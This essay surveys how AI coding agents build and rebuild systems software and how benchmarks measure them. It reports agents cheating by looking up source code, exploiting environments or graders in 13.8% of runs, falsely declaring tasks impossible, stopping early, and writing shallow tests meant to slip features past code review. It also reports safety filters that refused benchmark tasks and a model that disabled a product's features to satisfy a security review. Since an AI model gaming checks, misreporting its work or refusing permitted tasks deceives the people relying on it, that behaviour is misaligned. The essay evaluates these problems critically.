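The kernel was less novel than Suiche's narrator suggests in calling it "a problem with no prior solutions to copy". The open-source project ReactOS had been building a Windows-compatible system for years. *Announcing Neptune OS release v0.1.1* describes another project that put a Windows-style layer on top of a different kernel and borrowed a keyboard driver and a command prompt from ReactOS. Even if Fable 5 copied none of this code, it had a well-documented design to aim for.

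A request for something new has no such design to draw on. Suppose a company wants an operating system for delivery robots, in which one program steers and another sends video to a control room. If memory runs out, the kernel might stop the video so that the robot can keep steering. But if a remote operator needs the video to avoid people, the robot should brake before the video stops. The right choice depends on how the company runs its robots, so it can't be found in Windows or xv6. An agent could raise the question and might guess the answer correctly, but somebody who knows the business has to confirm it.

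Laurie Voss, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, says that finding out what people want and defining it precisely will become the whole job of making software. Voss adds that this work doesn't carry over from one piece of software to the next. The two kernels are a partial exception, because their makers avoided much of the work by reusing an old design. That approach works only as long as people are happy with what the design does.

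### Which decisions agents make well

*Claude Is Not a Compiler* (Bleecher Snyder, 2026) divides these decisions among the layers of software, which run from a company's vision through its strategy, product plans and code to the finished binary. Each layer adds decisions that the one above left open. A compiler makes the last set, such as which values to keep in registers, and most programmers happily leave these to it. Unlike a compiler, an agent can work on every layer at once. Bleecher Snyder thinks it does most individual jobs less well than an experienced specialist, but it can move between them without the meetings that separate specialists would need to coordinate.

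His company, exe.dev, rents out virtual machines, each with its own internet address. It needed a DNS server, which turns names into network locations, with copies around the world that always agreed. He and his colleagues chose the overall structure in person. A central server would send updates to outlying servers, each of which would keep its own copy. He then had several agents build the entire system separately, answered their questions and compared the results. The agents had made many important decisions without asking him, and their decisions differed.

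One of these concerned database rollbacks. Suppose an outlying server has copied entries 1 to 500. The central database then fails, rolls back to entry 480 and writes 20 new entries. The outlying server requests everything after entry 500 and receives nothing, so it appears to be up to date, but its last 20 entries are wrong. Bleecher Snyder eventually attached a random label to each entry to identify the history it belonged to. If the label on entry 500 doesn't match, the outlying server discards its copy and starts again.

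The agents had noticed by themselves that rollbacks were a problem, and noticing such problems is a large part of what people mean by understanding requirements. But they solved it in what he calls "wildly different ways", and someone who had built only one version wouldn't have known there was a choice to make. He wrote down the decisions that mattered, repeated the whole process twice, and then built the version he kept.

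A class at UT Austin uses a smaller example, a program that limits how often customers can use a service. Each customer has up to 10 tokens, which refill over time, and every request uses some. If a request needs 15, one program might report an error, while another might refuse it as if it could succeed later, so the customer may keep trying forever. Both programs are reasonable readings of the same instructions, and a programmer can't tell from skill alone which one the company wanted.

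Agents now seem to decide well when there is a known right answer or an established design. Fable 5 organised a kernel sensibly, and OSFoundry's agents chose data structures and locks that worked for most of their tasks. Agents are less reliable with rules that follow from an existing system but aren't stated in any one place, as with the NTFS header and the handle tables. When several answers are reasonable, they may choose one without saying so.

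They can also miss a requirement so obvious that nobody writes it down. Willison reported in October that a team had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. It secured the insecure features by turning them all off, and the team's product stopped working. This is only one incident, but Astra is a newer model than the GPT-5.5 that Zhang and colleagues used, so better models alone may not remove the problem. A plan like OSFoundry's, with a line requiring existing features to keep working, would at least have given a reviewer something to check against.

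More detailed instructions before the work starts won't always help if, as Ewerlöf argues, people discover what they want by building it. *the spec driven development triangle* (2026) makes a similar point about projects whose specifications and tests were good but not sufficient. Bleecher Snyder could still discover requirements by comparing several complete versions, which would have been prohibitively expensive for people to write. However, if every agent makes the same wrong decision, the versions will agree and the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

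His project also suggests that a person may not need to understand the requirements before the agent begins. Bleecher Snyder used language models to learn how DNS works, what had gone wrong with it in the past and how his design might fail. The telephone engineers of 1977 had to find George, but Bleecher Snyder could get much of the specialist knowledge from a model. He still had to recognise which differences between the versions mattered to his company.

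## Rebuilding existing programs without their source code

The compilers and kernels described so far were mostly single projects, and in many cases the person who chose the task also wrote the account of it. A benchmark removes some of that choice, because every model gets the same tasks, nobody helps the agent while it works, and hidden tests grade the result. In two benchmarks from 2026, the agent can run an existing program and read its manual but can't see the source code, and it has to write a complete program that behaves the same way. Ana's agent had much the same job with the old unpacker, except that Ana had already collected the archives to test it on.

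### How ProgramBench works

In *ProgramBench* (2026), Yang, Lieret and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked agents to rebuild 200 open-source programs. The programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. Several are systems software, such as the databases SQLite and DuckDB, the compression tools zstd and xz, the PHP interpreter, and the small C compiler tinycc. The set also includes FFmpeg.

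To prepare a task, the team has an agent compile the original program. An agent that can see the source code then writes the tests. It runs the program on many inputs and records what happens, including error messages and any files the program creates. It also measures which lines of the source code the tests reach, and adds tests for the parts they miss. The team discards any test that the original program doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program can pass.

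The agent being graded receives only the program and its usage documentation. File permissions let it run the program but not read the file's contents, so it can't reverse-engineer the machine code. It chooses the programming language and the structure of the code, and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours. It never sees the tests. The median program has 770 of them.

The agent has no internet access either, and a side experiment suggests this restriction is necessary. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. For three of the models, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on roughly half of those three models' tasks, so the true rate is uncertain.

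The tests are fairly thorough. In a sample of 100 programs, they reached about 80% of the code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. But they reached only 47% of FFmpeg's code, so even a perfect score would leave more than half of it untested. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a separate set of 50 tasks built on the same principle, adds controls for duplicated tests, faulty environments, cheating and unfair tasks.

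### From no programs to 38

In May, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully resolved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent stopped because it decided it was finished, and agents hardly ever ran out of time. GPT-5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all its code in one step. The May scores therefore measure persistence as well as ability. Carlini's script, which restarted his agents whenever they stopped, would probably have raised the scores.

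The first success came within a week, from a model that wasn't in the paper, and Lieret (2026) announced it in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 rebuilt cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal with falling characters, at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the Python version took 34 model calls and cost $3.17. On the official leaderboard from ProgramBench (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had fully resolved 0.5% of tasks (one program) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks.

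Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, has published later scores. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the June model 2% on ProgramBench, but this is best read as a score for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had put filters in front of Fable 5 to screen requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects, and when Fable 5 refused a task, Vals AI passed it to Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts the share of ProgramBench tasks that fell back in this way at 100%. The filters may have wrongly flagged the tasks as attempts to take software apart in search of security flaws.

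By September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) had reported a score of 7% for the next version, with older models again used where that version refused. On 9 November, the company's leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 19%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 18.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 5.5%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Programs fully resolved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Best of nine models | 0 |
| 11 May | GPT-5.5 | 1 |
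| June | Listed as Fable 5, effectively Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| September | Fable 5.1, with fallback models | 14 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 38 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored within one program of each other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is also what one would expect if Opus 5.5 had done most of the work for Fable 5.2, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5. Some of the rise since May comes from settings, because Vals AI ran the Fable models at maximum effort while Yang and colleagues used each company's defaults. Even so, the best score rose from zero to nearly one program in five within six months, so the May result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

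The 19% score doesn't show which 38 of the 200 programs the agents rebuilt. In May, the order of difficulty was roughly the same for every model, with small command-line tools among the easiest tasks and programs such as FFmpeg and PHP among the hardest. A hundred of the programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines, so all 38 could be small. The score is good evidence that an unattended agent can reproduce some real programs exactly, but it isn't evidence that an agent can rebuild SQLite.

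### The arithmetic of "almost"

Anthropic's own ProgramBench figures are far higher than these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8 and 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the public safeguards. Anthropic's figures must be something like the average share of tests passed, since Opus 4.8 fully resolved only about 2% of the programs in Vals AI's run.

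Both figures can be right because small failure rates add up over many tests, just as a compiler that handles 99.9% of source files can still fail on many large programs. If a rebuilt program has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each of 770 tests, it passes them all about 46% of the time. If the chance of failing each test is 1%, it passes them all about 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,300 programs. Such a program still passes 99% of its tests on average and would look finished to almost anyone who tried it. The "almost" category on the ProgramBench leaderboard is looser still, because a program can fail 38 of its 770 tests and qualify.

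The number of tests also strongly affects whether a program passes them all. If each test has a 0.1% chance of failure, a program with 224 tests, the fewest in the benchmark, passes them all about 80% of the time. A program with 14,645 tests, the most in the benchmark, does so about once in two million attempts. On this simple model, an agent could work equally carefully on both programs and still appear far better at the first.

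But real failures aren't independent, because one mistake often breaks many tests. When Opus 4.7 tried to rebuild cmatrix, its program failed 19 tests, and BestHub traced all of them to two small bugs. One was that the program treated colour names as case-sensitive. Two short fixes would have made this rebuild the benchmark's first success.

Suppose the 770 tests fall into 77 groups of ten, the tests in each group all depend on the same piece of code, and each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong. The average pass rate is still 99%, but the chance of a perfect score is 0.99 to the power 77, or about 46%, compared with 0.04% if the tests failed independently. One can therefore infer little from an average pass rate about how close a program is to being correct without also knowing how the failures cluster.

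The share of tests passed also doesn't measure how serious the remaining mistakes are. A user of cmatrix who types "GREEN" and gets an error can type "green" instead. If a rebuilt SQLite drops a row whenever a table has an unusual kind of index, the user may find out months later. A test suite counts each of these as a failed test. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failure can point to a fundamental flaw, and they treat the share of tests passed as useful only for comparing models with one another. That seems right for a database or a compiler.

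The same gap also appears when agents build web products. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit, whose customers build software by making requests to an agent. In the benchmark, agents build 17 web products modelled on widely used ones, through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser by working through a set of test plans, 544 in all. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

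Products have 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would deliver a perfect 32-plan product about 52% of the time. The best observed figure, 65%, is somewhat higher, as expected if failures cluster, although products with fewer plans would also raise it. Here too, the strict score rose quickly. On the products Replit has made public, it went from 3% to 53% over three successive releases of one model family, while the cost of a build fell by more than half.

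### Fourteen hours, and nineteen days

MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, covers fewer programs but lets agents work on them for much longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in June. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and biology. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read documentation, but has no source code or internet access.

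The main difference in design is that the agent sees some of the tests. It can run these any number of times and correct its program between runs. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't succeed by storing a table of the right answers. It also grades the new program on a separate system without the original, so a program that secretly calls the original will fail. A task counts as solved only if the output matches exactly on every test.

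The best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI fairly calls the rebuild near-perfect, but the task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

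Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It shows that an agent can keep working for that long, but it must have fallen short of a full solution, because The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model fully solved any of the large tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, also noted in late July that the hardest tasks were still beyond AI systems.

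Across all 25 programs, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. The Decoder reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved only about 30%, and that unsuccessful attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

Those percentages come from the MirrorCode paper and can't be compared with the scores on Epoch AI's current leaderboard, because the leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs, which models already rebuild reliably. A model that could rebuild all ten of those and six of the other fifteen would score 64% (16 of 25) under the paper's method and 40% (6 of 15) on the leaderboard.

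The token and time budgets also differ. In the paper, an agent could use up to 1 billion tokens on a small or medium program and had no time limit. The Epoch AI leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but stops each attempt after seven days. An agent that ran out of tokens halfway through a medium-sized program might now finish it, but the 19-day run would be stopped before it was half done. The paper used six programming languages for most programs, while the leaderboard uses two, usually Go and the much less common Ada. On the leaderboard, a model attempts each of the 30 combinations of program and language three times. Because of these differences, the same model could score higher or lower on the leaderboard than in the paper.

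### One model, two very different scores

Opus 4.7 fully resolved none of the programs in ProgramBench and 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode. The two benchmarks use different programs, and either set may contain code that the model remembered from training. Opus 4.7 also spent an average of only $3.81 per task in ProgramBench, compared with about 66 times as much on gotree in MirrorCode.

The spending limit probably explains little, because the ProgramBench agents nearly always stopped with time and steps to spare. The visible tests are a more likely explanation. In both benchmarks, the agent can run the original program to see what the new one should do, but it has to think of which cases to try. An agent rebuilding Ana's unpacker might try a dozen ordinary archives, see that they all work, and submit the result. If it also has a sample test with a 300-character file name, it can see that its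 version is unfinished. Luu had noticed the same weakness in the fuzzers that models write.

This supports the view that judgement moves to testing, since the sample tests are help that someone prepared before the run. It less clearly supports the need for an experienced engineer. MirrorCode's tests come partly from test suites written by the original programs' developers, and partly from real data and language models. ProgramBench's tests came from an agent that had the source code. For a program that already exists, an agent may be able to supply most of what Ana spent four days on. A proper comparison would give one model the same programs and budget, with and without the sample tests.

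### A C compiler in ten hours

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) included several pieces of systems software among its 20 long tasks. One task was to write a C compiler in Rust, like Carlini's, and match GCC on 896 tests. Another was to translate Kubernetes, a large system that runs software across many computers, from Go to Rust, with about 3,600 tests. Agents also had to write a decompressor for the Zstandard format and add a family of fast arithmetic instructions to an interpreter for WebAssembly, the format usually used for programs like Suiche's kernel in a browser.

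The people who proposed the tasks estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each, while the agents had 2 to 10 hours. Engineers wrote a working solution to every task, so all of them are possible.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of agent and model, with five attempts at each task, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The tasks also included copying web products and training AI models, so the overall figure doesn't measure performance on systems software alone. The strongest models in the test, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the newest. The reasons for failure are more informative than the score. Agents often checked their own work badly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early. Agents also stopped too early in ProgramBench.

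In 13.8% of the 1,300 runs, the agents tried to exploit the environment or the grading program. For a compiler, an obvious shortcut would be a small program that passes each file to GCC and so matches GCC on all 896 tests. Before accepting a task, the team had a separate agent search for such shortcuts, then closed the ones it found. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a compiler project faces the same problem, usually without a team to look for shortcuts.

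### What the original program decides

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the output should be. But a product manager may not know, or may have two customers who want opposite things. The original program always gives an answer, and the benchmark counts that answer as correct even if it is a bug. If Ana's old unpacker were one of the 200 programs, a new version that refused her twelve damaged archives would fail the tests, and one that silently lost half of each file would pass. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore evidence that agents can discover and implement existing behaviour, but almost no evidence that they can decide what a new system should do.

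The tests also cover only some of the behaviour that matters in systems software. ProgramBench excludes any test whose result varies from run to run, which would rule out most tests for two processors taking the same page of memory. It also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt database could be hundreds of times slower than the original, as SQLite was when Carlini's compiler built it, and still count as fully resolved. The rebuilding tasks don't include a kernel, so the benchmark doesn't test the hardest parts of Suiche's and Kurtzer's projects.

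Nobody has to maintain the rebuilt programs. Yang and colleagues compared the rebuilds that passed at least 75% of their tests with the originals. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15. The agents also wrote far fewer functions, and usually longer ones. Some of the difference in length comes from missing features and from the agents' frequent use of Python, which tends to need fewer lines. A short program can be easier to change than a long one, so these figures don't show whether the rebuilds would be hard to maintain.

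SlopCodeBench tests this more directly by making agents extend their own earlier code, over 196 stages in 36 problems. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra at its higher effort setting solved 69% of the stages when only the core behaviour counted, but 16% by the strict measure. Opus 5.5, which had rebuilt 37 of the ProgramBench programs, solved 14% by the strict measure at medium effort. The products in ViBench 2.0 also grow one request at a time, and the best models do much better there, so the low scores on SlopCodeBench may be partly due to how demanding its tests are. Both benchmarks fit work that would normally take a team months or years into one sitting, and the people making the requests already know what the next one will be.

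## How much depends on what the model was trained on

The programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are open source, so their source code was probably in the models' training data. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the models' successes. For the same reason, some engineers think the person directing an agent has to know what its model was trained on.

Lattner calls language models "distribution followers", meaning that they tend to produce solutions typical of the work they were trained on. If he is right, an engineer who knows a field well can guess where a model will do well, where it will apply a common convention to a case that needs a different one, and where it will have had few relevant examples to learn from.

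Suppose Ana's archive format resembles ZIP, except that it stores the time of each file's last change in universal time, while ZIP traditionally uses local time. An agent whose model was trained on thousands of ZIP unpackers may treat the times as local. Every extracted file would then have a time that is wrong by several hours, but all 400 archives would still pass because Ana's script compares only the contents of the files. An engineer who knows ZIP might expect this mistake and add a test for it. If the agent misread the file sizes instead, the first archive would fail, so nobody would need to predict the mistake. Knowing what the model was trained on is therefore most useful for predicting mistakes that the existing tests would miss.

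### The dispute over "clean-room"

Companies use clean-room design to reproduce what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the specification. Carlini used the term only to mean that his agents had no internet access. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (February 2026) called the term "somewhat misleading" because the model was trained on an enormous amount of material, almost certainly including GCC, Clang (LLVM's C compiler) and several smaller compilers.

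Lattner considers GCC and LLVM "clearly part of the training set" and thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. The compiler uses LLVM's names, such as GetElementPtr for an instruction that calculates an address. He also mentions reports of standard headers and utility code that closely resemble existing versions. He doesn't regard any of this as cheating, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

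The compiler writer behind Shape of Code also suspected copying at first, because the code was so well organised. He searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches. That is weak evidence, because a model can reproduce what a piece of code does without reproducing its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens in four open models. They compared each model with an earlier version that had not yet trained on a particular set of code, and asked both to complete functions from that set. A coding agent then ran the original function and both completions on about ten different inputs. The team counted a function as memorised in this sense if three things were true:

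- the trained model's completion behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs
- the earlier version's completion did not
- the trained model's text differed substantially from the original

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Near-copies of the text accounted for 0.3% to 1.0%. The team had selected short functions containing logic an owner might want to protect, so the percentages don't apply to a whole compiler. But the team also found that this kind of memorisation was associated with code that appears in the training data in many similar versions, and there are many C compilers.

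The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, objected to the experiment for a different reason. He thought the agents should have received the processor manuals and research papers on optimising compilers, and that the result would still have been clean-room. On this view, a clean room excludes the original code but not published knowledge.

Whether such work is legally or morally defensible is a separate question. Willison raises it about chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer used Claude Code to rewrite it after working on the original for more than ten years. Claude had very likely been trained on chardet too, and it read one of the old files during the rewrite. Willison found it hard to reach a confident answer.

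The earlier models' results on Carlini's task are more helpful than the label for judging what agents can do. Opus 4.5 had presumably trained on GCC and LLVM as well, but its compiler couldn't build any large project, so having compilers in the training data was clearly not enough to produce one that could.

The faults in the finished compiler don't correspond closely to gaps in the training data either. Shape of Code attributes the missing error checks to training on code that compiles. However, GCC and Clang contain those checks, and Clang's test suite includes many deliberately invalid programs, so the model had many examples to imitate. Compiler textbooks also cover the use of registers at length, yet the agents' compiler used registers badly. An expert reasoning from the training data would probably have expected both parts to go well.

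### Remembering a program or working it out

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

This caution is justified because memorisation could have a large effect even with a few exceptions in each direction. Suppose agents rebuilt 8 of 10 memorised programs and 5 of 15 others. They would have succeeded more than twice as often on the memorised programs, despite two failures there and five successes among the rest. Checking whether a model has memorised a particular program also can't detect help from similar ones. A model that remembers nothing of one Unix utility may have seen dozens of other programs that do the same job.

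Vetto points out that a model that saw a program in training can't necessarily reconstruct the code from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model that has learned that A is B often can't infer that B is A. Vetto also notes that four of the agents in the ProgramBench study spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to see what it did. An agent that could recite the source code would have had little reason to do that.

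Yang and colleagues tried to make recall harder by forbidding agents to use the original program's language. If models mainly repeated remembered code, every score should have fallen. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did drop noticeably, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. Python's share of runs rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may choose languages poorly, so a ban can push them towards one they use better. The ban may also have taken away a language that suited the two Opus models, in which case weaker recall would not be the cause of their lower scores.

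Switching to another programming language also does fairly little to stop a model from drawing on code it was trained on. Agents translated all of Bun from Zig to Rust, and if Lattner is right, Claude translated parts of LLVM without being given the source code.

Epoch AI's leaderboard is better designed to isolate the effect of language, since agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and the rarer Ada. The program and its tests stay the same, so a gap between the two versions would mostly reflect how well the model handles each language. But the headline score averages over both languages.

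The effect of familiarity also seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2026) estimated how much better eight open models did on inputs they had probably seen than on ones they probably hadn't. The results varied widely across 19 benchmarks, so an engineer can't correct for memorization by subtracting a fixed amount from a model's score.

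### Languages that almost nobody uses

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* tests a much more extreme case of unfamiliarity. The researchers gave six agents 80 short problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, in each of four deliberately strange languages. Programs in one of them, Whitespace, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Models had solved nearly all of the same problems in Python and JavaScript, so the researchers could attribute failures mainly to the language.

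The six agents' average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 86.9%. On the more familiar work in SWE-bench Verified, which uses ordinary Python projects, the same agents scored within seven percentage points of one another.

The strongest agents did well on the two hardest languages largely by writing programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. A Brainfuck program moves along a row of memory cells one step at a time and adds or subtracts one at a time. Moving a number from cell 3 to cell 7 takes four symbols to get there and four more to get back, and if the programmer later inserts a new cell between them, every such count has to change. The agents wrote Python programs, in effect small compilers, that gave the cells names, worked out the steps and printed the Brainfuck code.

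On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every hidden test. Nobody had suggested this method. When the researchers banned it, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Generators written in JavaScript worked about as well as those in Python, so the agents needed a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python.

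The agents wrote Brainfuck badly, as expected given how little of it exists, but the finished programs were better than this would suggest because the agents found a way to do most of the work in a language the models knew well. The test is limited because its problems were small and the rules of all four languages are public. A company's internal language might have hundreds of unwritten rules, and an agent can't write correct code without finding out what they are.

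The researchers also tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. Some runs received written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test locally. Others also received working Python code for common jobs, such as allocating cells and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems.

| Problems solved, of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and working code |
|---|---|---|---|
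| Brainfuck: Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck: GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck: Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98: Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98: GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98: Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Warning the agents about their weak spot did almost nothing, while the code made a huge difference to two of the three. This weakens the case for a director whose contribution is knowing to give such warnings. An expert didn't have to write the code either, because the researchers took it mainly from Opus 4.6's own sessions.

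### Well-known benchmarks and private code

The best evidence that memory inflates scores comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems are all public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks for up to 15 rounds each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini produced the corrected code and its line numbers when given only a task's identifier.

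OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required details the request never mentioned. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests expected a parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would therefore check the new behaviour. The request left out this requirement, but the model had learned about it in training. An agent working on the software at Ana's company would not have seen release notes for it in training, so a score on tasks like this one overstates how well agents can fill in missing requirements.

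About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8%, so it solved at least 11 of the flawed tasks. The more obvious explanation is that it remembered the missing details from its training, though it may have guessed some of them.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

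If memory matters this much, agents should do worse on code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results from September on ten tasks from companies' private code, with each model making eight attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%, a difference of only four attempts out of 80.

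These scores are far below those on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks are harder. In one, the agent must repair an invoicing service so that each business charges the right tax. Some businesses set their own rate, others use an outside tax service, and some collect nothing, while certain customers are exempt everywhere. The agent must also report addresses that the tax service rejects without holding up the invoice, and file each sale once the customer has paid. A strong agent could fail a task like this on a public project too.

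Scores can fall a long way even on public code. LLVM's source and past fixes have been on the internet for years, but Gemini 3 Flash did far worse on LLVM's problems than on SWE-bench Verified. To show that privacy itself lowers scores, Specific Labs would have to match each private task with a public one of similar size, language and vagueness. The code in its sample task is also written in TypeScript, an extremely common language, so an agent has to learn one company's rules but not a new way of programming.

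### What an engineer could do with the knowledge

AdaCore's *memcp* (2026) gives a detailed example of an expert helping an agent in a rare language. An AdaCore engineer wanted to rewrite a Python program, which stores memories for AI agents, in SPARK. SPARK is a subset of Ada with a tool that can prove properties of the code, and here the goal was to prove that the program would never fail with a runtime error. Models' training data contains vastly less SPARK than Python. Even so, the agent wrote all the code, and the project took little more than a week of part-time attention. The engineer reports that agents can now write and prove ordinary SPARK unaided, and calls the progress since early 2026 "frankly breathtaking".

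The agent had trouble where the SPARK code called libraries in other languages, which the proof tool can't analyze. One library function, Changes, returns the number of database rows the last operation changed. The agent declared it as an ordinary function, which SPARK treats as always returning the same result for the same input. If a program deletes three rows, calls Changes, deletes five more and calls it again, the real results are 3 and 5, but the tool would treat them as equal and could then prove something false about the program. The agent was also ignoring 148 warnings, some of which pointed to this kind of mistake. The engineer worked through them with the agent until none were left.

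The engineer needed to know SPARK for this, but it is much less clear whether he needed to know about the training data. A SPARK expert who had never thought about training data would have seen the same warnings and understood them. Someone who knew only that SPARK was rare would have expected trouble with the whole language, though most of it caused none, and couldn't have corrected the declaration of Changes. AdaCore has since added the missing knowledge to the instructions it publishes for agents, so the next engineer may not have to supply it.

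Still, knowing roughly what is common in the training data could change several decisions. Engineers could choose a widely used language when they can, and provide working examples when they can't. They could focus tests on the places where a system departs from convention, like the times in Ana's archives. They could also give less weight to a high score on a public benchmark when deciding whether to trust an agent with private code.

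None of this requires detailed knowledge of the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training sets, so a director can only use public material to estimate what a model was trained on. These estimates go out of date, since AdaCore's engineer found that more and more SPARK was becoming routine for agents.

The studies above vary the program, the language or the help an agent receives, but not what the person directing it knows about the training data. It would be fairly easy to measure the effect of this knowledge directly with an open model such as OLMo 3, which Meeus and colleagues used, because its training data are public. Researchers could ask equally experienced engineers to predict which of 50 tasks an agent will fail, after one group searches the training data and another spends the same time trying the agent on similar tasks.

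## Whether the code can be trusted without an expert reading it

An engineer who can't predict where an agent will go wrong can still check its code. The main methods are example tests, fuzzing, comparison with an oracle, exhaustive checking of thread orderings, and formal verification. They find different faults, and a single locking mistake shows most of the differences.

### A deadlock that ordinary tests miss

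Suppose an agent writes a function that moves a file from one folder to another. The function locks the source folder, then the target folder, moves the file, and unlocks both. A backup program uses it to move a file from folder A to folder B at the same moment that a mail program uses it to move one from B to A. The backup program locks A and the mail program locks B. Each then waits forever for the other to release its folder, which is called a deadlock. The usual fix is to number the folders and always lock the lower number first, whichever way the file is going.

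The fault rarely shows. Suppose the function takes its second lock 50 nanoseconds after its first, and a server makes one move per second in each direction at random times. Each move from A to B then has about a 1 in 10 million chance of ending in a deadlock, or about one deadlock every four months. A company with 1,000 such servers would have one about every three hours. Writing the function in Rust wouldn't help, because the compiler doesn't check for deadlocks.

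| Check | What it finds | What it misses | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Mistakes in cases somebody thought of | All other cases | Inputs and the right results |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and broken rules on unexpected inputs | Wrong results that break no stated rule | An input generator and the rules |
| Comparison with an oracle | Differences from the oracle on the inputs tried | The oracle's own mistakes | A trusted program |
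| Exhaustive checking of orderings | Every deadlock in a small scenario | Faults that need a bigger scenario | The scenario and the rules |
| Formal verification | Every violation of the stated property | Anything the property leaves out | The property and a model of the machine or language |

A test might move a file from A to B and check that it arrived. The faulty function passes, and would pass a thousand more such tests run one after another. Agents write such tests in seconds, but Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about quality finds them poor. One of these people, the compiler engineer Em Chu, thinks that models aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review".

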